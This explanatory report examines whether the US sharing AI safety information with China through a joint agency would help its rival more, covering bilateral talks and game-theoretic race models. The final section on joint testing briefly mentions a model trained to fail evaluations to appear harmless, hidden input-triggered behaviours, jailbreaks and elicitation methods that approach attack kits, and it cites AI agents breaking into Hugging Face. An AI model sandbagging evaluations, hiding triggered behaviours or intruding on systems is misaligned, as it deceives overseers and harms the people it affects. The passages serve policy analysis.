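# Relative-gains concerns about sharing AI safety information with China in a joint agency

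## What a joint agency would exchange, and where US–China talks stand

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and in 2026 both governments said that people should stay in control of it. Researchers, company heads and diplomats have for years proposed an international agency to manage the technology's risks. In the proposals considered here, members would test AI models together, report accidents to each other and share research on making models safer. A standing objection from the realist school of international relations is that such an exchange could help a country's rival more than the country itself.

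The objection depends on whether one counts absolute or relative gains. Absolute gains are what each party gains, whatever the others gain. Relative gains are what one party gains compared with its rival. Suppose two bakeries on the same street could share a delivery van, which would save one of them 100 dollars a month and the other 300. Both would gain in absolute terms, so if the owners care about nothing else, they should buy the van. In relative terms, the first bakery would fall 200 dollars behind the other every month, and its neighbour may well use the difference to cut its bread prices.

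Realists think that states are in the same position as the first bakery, but with no court or police force above them. A partner that grows stronger through cooperation can later use that strength as it likes. Theorists have tried to settle with formal models how large this danger has to be before a state should turn down a real benefit. In AI, the United States is currently the leader and China the laggard, so the worry about helping the other side is mostly an American one.

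### What an agency would pass between its members

Designs for an AI agency tend to borrow from two older bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it passes on warnings of nuclear accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common standards for civil aviation and audits whether governments enforce them, and its rules require states to investigate air accidents and circulate the findings. An AI agency based on the IAEA would send its own evaluators to examine models, while one based on ICAO would let national bodies examine them and check that they did it properly. The difference matters a lot to anyone worried about leaks, because the IAEA approach brings foreigners much closer to the models.

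"Sharing safety information" is also too loose a phrase to be for or against. It covers at least three sorts of material.

One kind of information a joint agency could exchange is test results and test methods. A result can be a single number, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completed. A method contains more information, including the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Two states could exchange either without testing together. Joint evaluation goes further, with bodies of two or more states testing a model together, or separately with shared methods.

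States could also exchange reports of incidents in which an AI system did something harmful or unexpected, as when agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A state could send a full report or a sanitised one, with the details useful to a rival removed.

Safety research is the broadest of the three and includes papers, code and the experience of the people who did the work. The fear here is capability spillover, an increase in what AI systems can do that results from work meant to make them safer. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful as a product or a weapon.

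### The official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China have no joint agency of this kind, and their talks have been limited and interrupted. They recognised the need for formal talks in November 2023 and met in Geneva six months later. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) called the results modest.

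The Geneva talks were difficult partly because the two sides sent different kinds of delegations. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, this was because Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. This mismatch made the meeting poorly suited to sharing test methods, even if either side had wanted to.

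In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the next dialogue, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Neither side had to share technical information to make this declaration of principle. The Geneva channel then lapsed when the US administration changed, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed.

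Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. This time, trade negotiators are handling the talks. According to a Chinese Ministry of Commerce statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up the AI dialogue inside their existing economic consultations and held a first session during the round of 20 to 23 September in New York and Washington. Having the same people discuss AI accidents and tariffs gives the talks senior backing, but it also makes it easy for either side to treat safety as something to bargain with.

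The leaders endorsed the arrangement at the White House later that week. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which AFP quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), provides for a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) has the same two items but calls the technology AI. Some press accounts, including Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, described the November talks as the first, which is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Ministry's account of a session in September.

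The incident channel is the firmest part of the agreement, but it is still mostly an outline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would trigger it or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution set the bar higher, at accidents that do serious physical or economic damage, for example when an AI system attacks a hospital's computers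 by mistake and the hospital has to close. Triolo's trigger, unlike Chan's, would include break-ins that hurt nobody.

The most specific official statement on test methods came from Bessent on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He presented the coming summit in Shenzhen as the occasion to advance the dialogue. This was an expectation, and a fairly limited one, because exchanging best practices involves less than sharing the test results for a particular model, and even less than evaluating models jointly.

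As of 21 November, there is no confirmation that the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the website of China's State Council, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, but it does not mention a dialogue session. Bessent discussed the trip's achievements on CNBC the next day. The Reuters report of that interview, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a session or any exchange of testing practices either. The deadline set in September runs to the end of November, so a round could still take place, or one may already have taken place without being announced.

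Bessent claimed that the summit produced an agreement that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement. That would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. In it, Xi says that AI should always remain under human control, but it includes no agreement on military operations. It would be unwise to rely on Bessent's claim until Beijing publishes something similar.

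The US and China have agreed on a channel for incident reports but not on what would trigger a report. On test methods, there is a statement of intent. Neither government has announced anything on sharing safety research.

A joint agency looks further away than any of this. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any form of "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and has recently founded its own international organisation for AI cooperation. In September, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new bilateral dialogue followed the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路*, the spokesman restated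 the case for the UN and added that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington directly.

### How large the American lead is

The size of the lead matters to the whole argument because it determines how much the leader has to lose and how quickly the laggard could use what it learns. Existing claims about its size are imprecise and refer to different things.

Bessent's estimate of China's lag is the boldest. He told CNBC in November that the Chinese are "probably many years behind", referring to their attempt to build their own supply of chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. He cited a shortage of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip and the best that China may buy under licence. Weak orders are odd evidence for a long lag. They could mean that Chinese firms are struggling, but they could equally mean that the firms have alternatives,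 or that Beijing would rather they bought at home. Bessent is also one of the officials who have to defend the chip restrictions.

The claims about AI as a whole are rankings of the two countries. Trump put the United States first and China second at a press conference on 20 November. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, was more careful. He said at a panel that VOA covered that the United States has an advantage, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

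A country can be many years behind in chips but only slightly behind in models, because it can still train strong models by using more of its worse chips, renting chips abroad or finding more efficient methods. The gap in models matters more for a joint agency, because test methods and safety papers contain knowledge about models that a competent laboratory could use within months, but almost nothing about how to manufacture a processor. An official who cites the chip gap to show that talks are safe is therefore relying on the part of the lead that talks could hardly affect.

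One could measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months by giving both countries' best models the same tests and finding how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. That figure would still miss anything the laboratories have built but not released.

It is also unclear whether a larger American lead helps or hinders cooperation. Bessent thinks a lead makes cooperation possible. In May, he said that Washington could have "wholesome discussions" with the Chinese on AI "because we are in the lead", and doubted that the same talks would be happening if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). McGuire thinks cooperation is hard because the race is close. Both views imply that American interest in talks would shrink as China catches up. But a country that is far ahead also has more to teach, so a large lead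 may make talks easier to hold while making each disclosure more valuable to the other side.

### The objection and the reply

Trump has put the objection most bluntly. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), citing CBS News, quotes him as saying on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins." If that is literally true, absolute gains hardly count, because anything that brings China closer to winning is a loss for the United States, even if both sides benefit. Bessent made a defensive version of the argument, telling CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using in cyberattacks.

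But neither man was arguing against talks. At the same press conference, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards. Cui Fan, a trade scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. That fairly describes a state that cooperates but still cares about relative gains. In these remarks, nobody explained how a test method or an accident notice would shrink the lead. Triolo came closer to the practical problem when he said that the incident channel would last only if the two sides found a way to protect sensitive information.

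The case for exchanging safety information starts from dangers that neither country can protect itself from alone. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argued that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete. She is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has published a longer version of the argument. Because each side already expects the worst of the other, a cyber incident caused by AI could look like a deliberate attack. AI could also lower the technical barriers to biological weapons, so that a small group could do what once took a state laboratory. On this view, neither country would benefit from either outcome.

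A realist can accept that shared danger gives both sides something to gain from talking and still ask which side would gain more. The shared-danger argument works best for incident notices, where a message that an intrusion was accidental may prevent a crisis for both governments while revealing little to the recipient about how to build a model. It is weaker for test methods and weaker still for research, where the content is useful in itself.

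Bessent's complaint about dangerous Chinese models gives advocates of sharing a better argument than shared danger does. If attackers are using those models against American targets, making the models safer would directly benefit the United States, and American laboratories have some of the knowledge that would help. Withholding that knowledge protects the American lead but leaves the models dangerous.

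## When a rival's larger gain outweighs one's own

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known version of the realist argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that even when a deal would benefit both sides, a state has to ask "Who will gain more?", and that it may be prudent to refuse.

Joseph Grieco put the argument into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

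U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's model, a deal's worth to a state depends on the state's own gain, its partner's gain, and k, the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If k were zero, only absolute gains would count. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies. He expected it to be larger when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the deal concerns security rather than trade, when the state's relative power is already falling, and when the partner can easily turn its gains into power. Most of these conditions apply to the United States and China on AI, so a realist would expect a high k, though nobody has measured it.

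### Putting numbers into the formula

Suppose that sharing a set of test methods would be worth 10 units to the United States and 14 to China, a gap of 4. For the United States, U is its own gain minus k times the gap. At k = 1, U is 6, so it should share. At k = 2.5, U is 0. At k = 3, U is −2, so it should refuse.

The break-even value of k is V divided by (W − V), so the size of the gap matters as much as the attitude towards it. If China gained 11 instead of 14, the United States should share at any k below 10. That China would gain more is therefore a weak objection without a rough estimate of how much more.

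The two countries could also change the terms. If China gave back something that was worth 2 to the United States and reduced China's own gain by 2, both would gain 12, and the objection would disappear at every value of k. Grieco himself expected states to look for balanced deals like this.

### Adding a catastrophe that would hit both sides

Suppose that an AI catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each country, and that sharing cuts its probability from 10% to 5%. Each country avoids an expected loss of 5, so V rises to 15 and W to 19, and the gap is still 4. At k = 3, U is now 15 − 12 = 3, so a deal that the United States should have refused becomes worth taking. The United States would break even if sharing cut the probability by only two percentage points.

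The result is this simple because the catastrophe harms both sides equally. The table shows how U changes when the harm is unequal or when sharing makes the catastrophe more likely.

| Effect of sharing on the catastrophe | V | W | U at k = 1 | U at k = 2.5 | U at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Probability falls 5 points; each side would lose 100 | 15 | 19 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
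| Probability falls 5 points; the US would lose 100 and China 150 | 15 | 21.5 | 8.5 | −1.25 | −4.5 |
| Probability rises 5 points; each side would lose 100 | 5 | 9 | 1 | −5 | −7 |

The third row shows a strange result, in which a state with k = 3 likes the deal less because it also prevents a disaster that would have hurt the rival more. This may be a reason to doubt that any sane government has a k of 3 when the stakes are this high. It also means an appeal to shared danger will not persuade someone who thinks the danger is mainly the other side's problem.

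The last row is the most worrying. Sharing could raise the risk if it helps the side that is behind build dangerous systems sooner, or makes either side more willing to use them. We cannot use Grieco's formula to predict whether the probability will rise or fall.

### More than two states, and whether force is usable

Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, replied that the argument depends heavily on there being only two states. When there are several rivals, a state that cooperates with one falls behind that partner but pulls ahead of everyone outside the deal. As a simplified illustration, if a second rival gains nothing from the exchange and the United States compares itself with the average of the two, the average rival gain is 7, and U = 10 − k(7 − 10) = 10 + 3k. Sharing is then worthwhile at any k, and a state that worries more about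 its position should be more willing to share.

This reply does not help much with AI, because the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else, and even an agency with fifty members would have only two contenders for first place.

Snidal also found, more usefully here, that relative gains matter far less when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if neither does. A government whose AI agent has accidentally broken into a foreign network may gain nothing by keeping quiet, whatever the other government does. Sharing research is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would like to read the other's work and keep its own secret.

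Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, dropped the assumption that states care about gaps in gains for their own sake. States in his model try only to maximize their own gains, but after they cooperate, either may attack, and the one that has gained more is more likely to win. Unequal gains therefore deter them from cooperating when the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make an attack tempting, but not when those losses are too high. On this account, k reflects whether the rival could gain by using force.

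Both countries have nuclear weapons, so a full-scale war between them would be ruinous, and Powell's argument therefore seems to favour sharing. But AI might change that. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) mentions automated systems that could find another country's nuclear weapons, which might let an attacker destroy them before the victim could respond. Cyberattacks are also a kind of force, and they involve much smaller losses than war. Powell's condition probably holds for most of what a joint agency would exchange, but it would fail for information that brought systems for finding nuclear weapons much closer.

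### Trading discoveries for restraint

Grieco, Snidal and Powell wrote about cooperation in general. Newer models deal with races for a dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary working paper, presents one in which the leader in a race can sometimes do best by giving away part of its technology, a result that should surprise a realist.

In every turn of the model, both states choose whether to do research. Doing research lowers a state's utility by 1 and may produce a discovery that adds a unit to its stock of knowledge. It may also cause a failure that harms both states. The race ends when a state reaches "transformative AI", which happens at some unknown level of knowledge. The winner gains utility every turn from then on, and the loser loses utility.

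Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing permanently.

Each transfer is a loss to the leader. In the main numerical example, a unit that only the leader knows is worth 0.9 to it every turn, but once the laggard knows it too, each side gets 0.45. In return, the leader is guaranteed to finish first, and there are fewer failures because only one side is now trying out new technology. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research.

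The pact holds in that example only if the gap is exactly two units. At a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather race. At three or more, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It does not appear in every case. If ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, and if they bring a lot, no gap makes the pact work.

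Higher stakes can make a leader more willing to share. The example sets the penalty for losing the race at 4 per turn. When Stafford and Trager reduced it to 1, the leader no longer feared losing enough to share at any gap, and the pact collapsed. So a leader may keep cooperating because it believes the winner takes everything.

In the model, the pact can sometimes survive without good monitoring. Under some assumptions it holds even when the laggard can do research in secret, for instance if transformative AI is many turns away or failures do serious damage. It can also hold when the leader can hide its discoveries, provided that the leader hands over a unit of technology on a fixed schedule. Paying the laggard in money works in some cases. In others it fails because the gap keeps growing until the leader no longer needs to pay, and a laggard that foresees this will not sign. Sharing technology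 keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and got a right to civilian nuclear technology. The parallel is reasonable, but they acknowledge some evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of the same studies, however, found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

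The larger difficulty is that the pact would require China to give up the race for the most powerful AI and let the United States win it. Nothing in the official talks comes close to that. A joint agency would require much less and share much less, so the model doesn't show that exchanging safety information would be stable. It does show that a leader concerned about its position can have selfish reasons to help a laggard. The model has no way to convert months of lead into units of knowledge, so no one knows whether the present gap equals one unit, two or ten.

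### Laggards who cut corners

In the pact, the laggard can safely use knowledge that the leader has already tested. Stafford and colleagues drop this assumption in their model, which also comes from a preliminary working paper, and ask when states deploy a technology before they understand it.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level over time. Every turn, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or (at the second level) deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, the technology is safe. A disaster lowers each side's utility by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's utility by e, which the paper calls enmity and sets between 0 and 1, so both sides always prefer defeat to disaster.

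The first result is risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a safety measure has made each act less dangerous. In an example with fairly low enmity (e = 0.3), one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states hold back, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore end their restraint and raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Further improvements would lower that chance again, because neither state would have any restraint left to abandon.

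This is a serious argument against sharing small advances in safety, but it applies only where states are holding back out of fear. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries had so far refrained from fielding. The argument is much weaker for the chatbots and coding agents that companies already sell. It is also weaker between bitter enemies. With e raised to 0.6 in the example, the states are willing to deploy at higher levels of risk, so a safety improvement is more likely to reduce the danger. On this logic, the case for giving safety research to a rival gets stronger as relations get worse, which is roughly the opposite of what Grieco's formula implies.

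Enmity also determines whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. In the model, the laggard's choice depends on the harm of losing multiplied by the chance that its inferior technology would work. If this product is high, the laggard takes the risk of competing at once, and catching up lowers the overall risk because it can then compete with a version it understands better. If the product is lower, the laggard waits, and catching up raises the overall risk. If it is very low, both players wait until the technology is safe. These results hold only for certain combinations of risk and speed of progress, and the paper assumes the safest outcome that the players' incentives allow, so real states could do worse.

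The pattern is similar with three or more racers. A single leader is safest when enmity is low or the laggards' technology is poor, and a tie is safest when enmity is high and the laggards' technology is good. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. Adding states may weaken the relative-gains objection, as Snidal argued, without making the race less dangerous.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 338 participants on whether people who fall behind take more risks. Participants played in pairs, choosing each round between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's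 own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The data did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis and is less certain than the title implies. In the fullest statistical model, players who had just chosen Safe against a Safe opponent were less likely to switch to Unsafe the further ahead they were. That effect only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect changed sign, from −0.296 to +0.170.

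The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. In the same model, seeing the other player choose Unsafe raised a player's odds of choosing it too by about 80%. This is some support for the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals. But in this experiment the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas the race models are about disasters that hit everyone, and the players had nothing to share. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence on whether sharing safety information would calm a race or speed it up.

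### Letting a rival see how far ahead one is

Two states that compared test results would learn something about who is ahead, even if they shared no research. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied how that knowledge affects safety.

Each state in their model starts with some level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. What is left is its performance. The chance that state i beats state j depends on the difference in performance and on a number m, for decisiveness:

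P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × difference))

The larger m is, the more a performance lead raises a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 60% of the time when m is 2 and 98% when m is 20. The winner then deploys the technology, and a disaster is more likely the less the winner invested in safety.

Revealing the two states' capabilities can reduce competition and let them be more careful if they turn out to be far apart, but it can lead both to cut safety to get ahead if they turn out to be close. In the limit where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, the leader is perfectly safe if the gap is 0.9 but has a 50% chance of disaster if the gap is 0.45.

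In the main example, openness is on average safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is low in the early stages of a technology, when luck matters a lot, and high near the end, when everyone knows what to build. If so, exchanging test results is a good idea early on and may become a bad one later. It is hard to say where AI is on this scale. The model also includes a third case, in which neither side knows even its own capability, which is never riskier than secrecy but which no agency could arrange.

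They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Openness would have helped in that case. But the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 revealed a close contest, and the Americans sped up. They chose these examples to fit the theory, so the examples are weak evidence for it.

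An important limit of this model is that states choose their level of safety once and cannot watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow for such responses and find a clearer benefit from openness. Their players are two companies, although they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each company can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate that neither controls. If the best system gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible.

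The two companies race when the risk is low and hold each other to a safe pace when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects of the other. If the companies can hide new capabilities for a while, a safe pace is harder to maintain, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

This model also includes a simple measure of relative gains. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, where α is larger than β. The speed of safety research, as a fraction of the companies' top speed, is g. If two companies start level at the edge of safety, pacing together beats racing together once the risk of disaster exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). With g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, this threshold is 0.1, or about a 10% risk per year if the rates are annual. If β rises to 0.45, the threshold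 drops to 0.025. A strong concern for relative position therefore makes joint restraint more valuable, because the pair gain less by racing when each company suffers more from the other's progress. The temptation to cheat remains, because a company that moves ahead alone still gains at rate α.

### Giving safety knowledge to the laggard

Of these models, only the one in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) quantifies what happens when safety knowledge itself passes from leader to laggard. The laggard is six months behind, would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, and learns about safety at half the leader's rate. These numbers describe a scenario and come partly from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. They are extremely pessimistic. A leader developing at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe even without a rival.

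Gan first considers a scenario in which both countries develop AI that is better than the top human experts in every field. If both race at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 99%. If the laggard also adopts half of the leader's progress in safety, the chance falls to 94%, a reduction that would hardly justify a treaty. If the leader instead slows down, putting 7.7% of its computing power into making models more capable and 25% into safety, the chance is 90% without sharing and 35% with it. In this scenario, sharing safety knowledge therefore reduces the risk much more when the leader has taken the time to produce it.

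The second calculation covers an agreement to pause, in which both countries stop making their models more capable and pay for inspections, but each is tempted to continue in secret. The payoffs combine shared danger and relative position. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4, and a catastrophe destroys both. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of inspections, and an open race is worth 1. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 difference, and lower development costs account for the other 0.6.

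The supply of computing power keeps growing during the pause, which shortens the time a laggard would need to catch up by cheating, from 12 months at the start to fewer than six after two years. The less time the leader has to react, the more inspection the agreement requires. At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and inspections begin to cost more than the agreement is worth.

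Gan then assumes that the laggard matches the leader's safety research for as long as both comply, and that this cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. The value of keeping the pause rises to 2.6, the countries can tolerate a catch-up time as short as 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The exact dates depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Doubling the cost of inspections prevents the agreement from starting at all, and using the scenario's own, higher risks leaves about four months in which it could work.

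The result also assumes that better safety research does not speed up the laggard's progress, which a realist would dispute. At month 18.9, the laggard needs 6.89 months to catch up, and the agreement with matched safety research can tolerate a catch-up time as short as 5.44 months. By this rough estimate, the extra six and a half months would disappear if the shared work also made the laggard about 27% faster (6.89 ÷ 5.44 = 1.27). The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the estimate ignores the growth in computing power while the laggard is catching up.

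## What joint testing of a model reveals

Whether an exchange speeds up the country that is behind depends on what the two sides share. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) group the dangers of working with a rival into four types. Cooperation could make the world's best AI systems more capable. It could advance the rival in particular, which is the relative-gains worry. It could also expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks, or give a hostile partner an opening for sabotage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

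Suppose that American and Chinese government institutes test an unreleased American model together to find out how well it can hack. (American testers can simply download many Chinese models, so a test of an American one shows the problem better.)

### Access to the model

The developer first decides how much access to give the testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. With grey-box access, they also see some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and they may train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change nearly everything inside the model as it runs.

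Even black-box access may include the raw reasoning a model writes before its answer, or a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Chinese testers would learn what the next American model can do before its release, and they could keep its answers to train Chinese models. A dishonest tester could also prepare a real cyberattack with the version that doesn't refuse.

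Deeper access reveals how the developer built the model. Testers can sometimes work out details of its size and architecture from word probabilities alone, and white-box access might let a skilled team reconstruct some of its parameters. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers reach it through a restricted interface.

Black-box access leaks the least information about a model, but it also produces the least reliable tests. Testers can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs. A joint test designed to protect the developer could therefore miss the hacking ability that testers were looking for.

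Testers also ask for information about the model. A developer might tell them which topics it left out of the training data, or explain in full how it collected, filtered and mixed that data. The full explanation would probably help a competing laboratory more than any test score, because the laboratory could copy the method.

Testers who spend weeks with a company's engineers may also pick up tacit knowledge, or know-how that isn't written down. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects most outside evaluations to get at least 20 business days. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, had a week or less. That limited how much know-how they could absorb, but also made it harder to find problems that weren't obvious.

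### The tests and the elicitation

The choice of tests can expose secrets unrelated to how the model works. A demanding hacking test may draw on unpublished knowledge of how to break into real systems, and a test for biological weapons may need correct answers about making them. A Chinese institute that helped write such tests could learn what American specialists know and which attacks they worry about. Tests of whether a model produces false or biased content carry much less of this risk, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals focus on such subjects.

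A test of a dangerous ability is also useful to anyone trying to build that ability, because it shows whether each new version is an improvement. The testers also need to keep the questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to score well on them, or to fail them and appear harmless.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers run the tasks, read the failed attempts, change the prompt, the tools or the number of tries, and run the tasks again. Bucknall and colleagues give the simple example of telling models to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. It became a useful testing technique, and some developers have since built it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models.

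Elicitation methods are highly sensitive because a rival can apply them to its own models, sometimes without any new training, whereas a score only shows how good somebody else's model is. A method that brings out a dangerous ability may also be dangerous itself. For example, a set of prompts and tools that brings out a model's best hacking is close to a working attack kit.

But a lot of elicitation advice is already public. In July 2026, government testing institutes finished guidance that covers how to improve elicitation through repeated trials, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Chinese laboratories can read it, and their own engineers also work on getting more out of their models. The concern is mainly about unpublished techniques, especially for hacking and weapons, and their value changes as methods spread. *Which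 Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that institutes keep monitoring the changing factors behind their decisions to share.

### Records and results

Testers need to record the version of the model, its settings, the prompts, the answers and the scoring so that others can check their work. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, proposes giving different audiences different amounts of this record. The public would get a description without details that help attackers, trusted government bodies would get more, and the developer would learn which weaknesses it needs to fix. This arrangement would keep little from a partner in a joint test, who would have helped produce the full record.

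A single test score is an imprecise measure of a model's ability. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that scored 87 might be no better. One such score would give China only a vague idea of the American lead, so it would do little to cause either the caution or the racing that Emery-Xu and colleagues expect from openness. Results from many large tests would measure the lead more precisely.

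The full transcripts are much more valuable because they contain the model's answers, the elicitation prompts and any jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. A rival could use a new jailbreak before the developer fixed it. At the other extreme, Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI told the testing organisation METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. That statement revealed almost nothing, but METR had to trust that it was true.

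### How evaluations compare with other joint work

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of cooperation against their four risks.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
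| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

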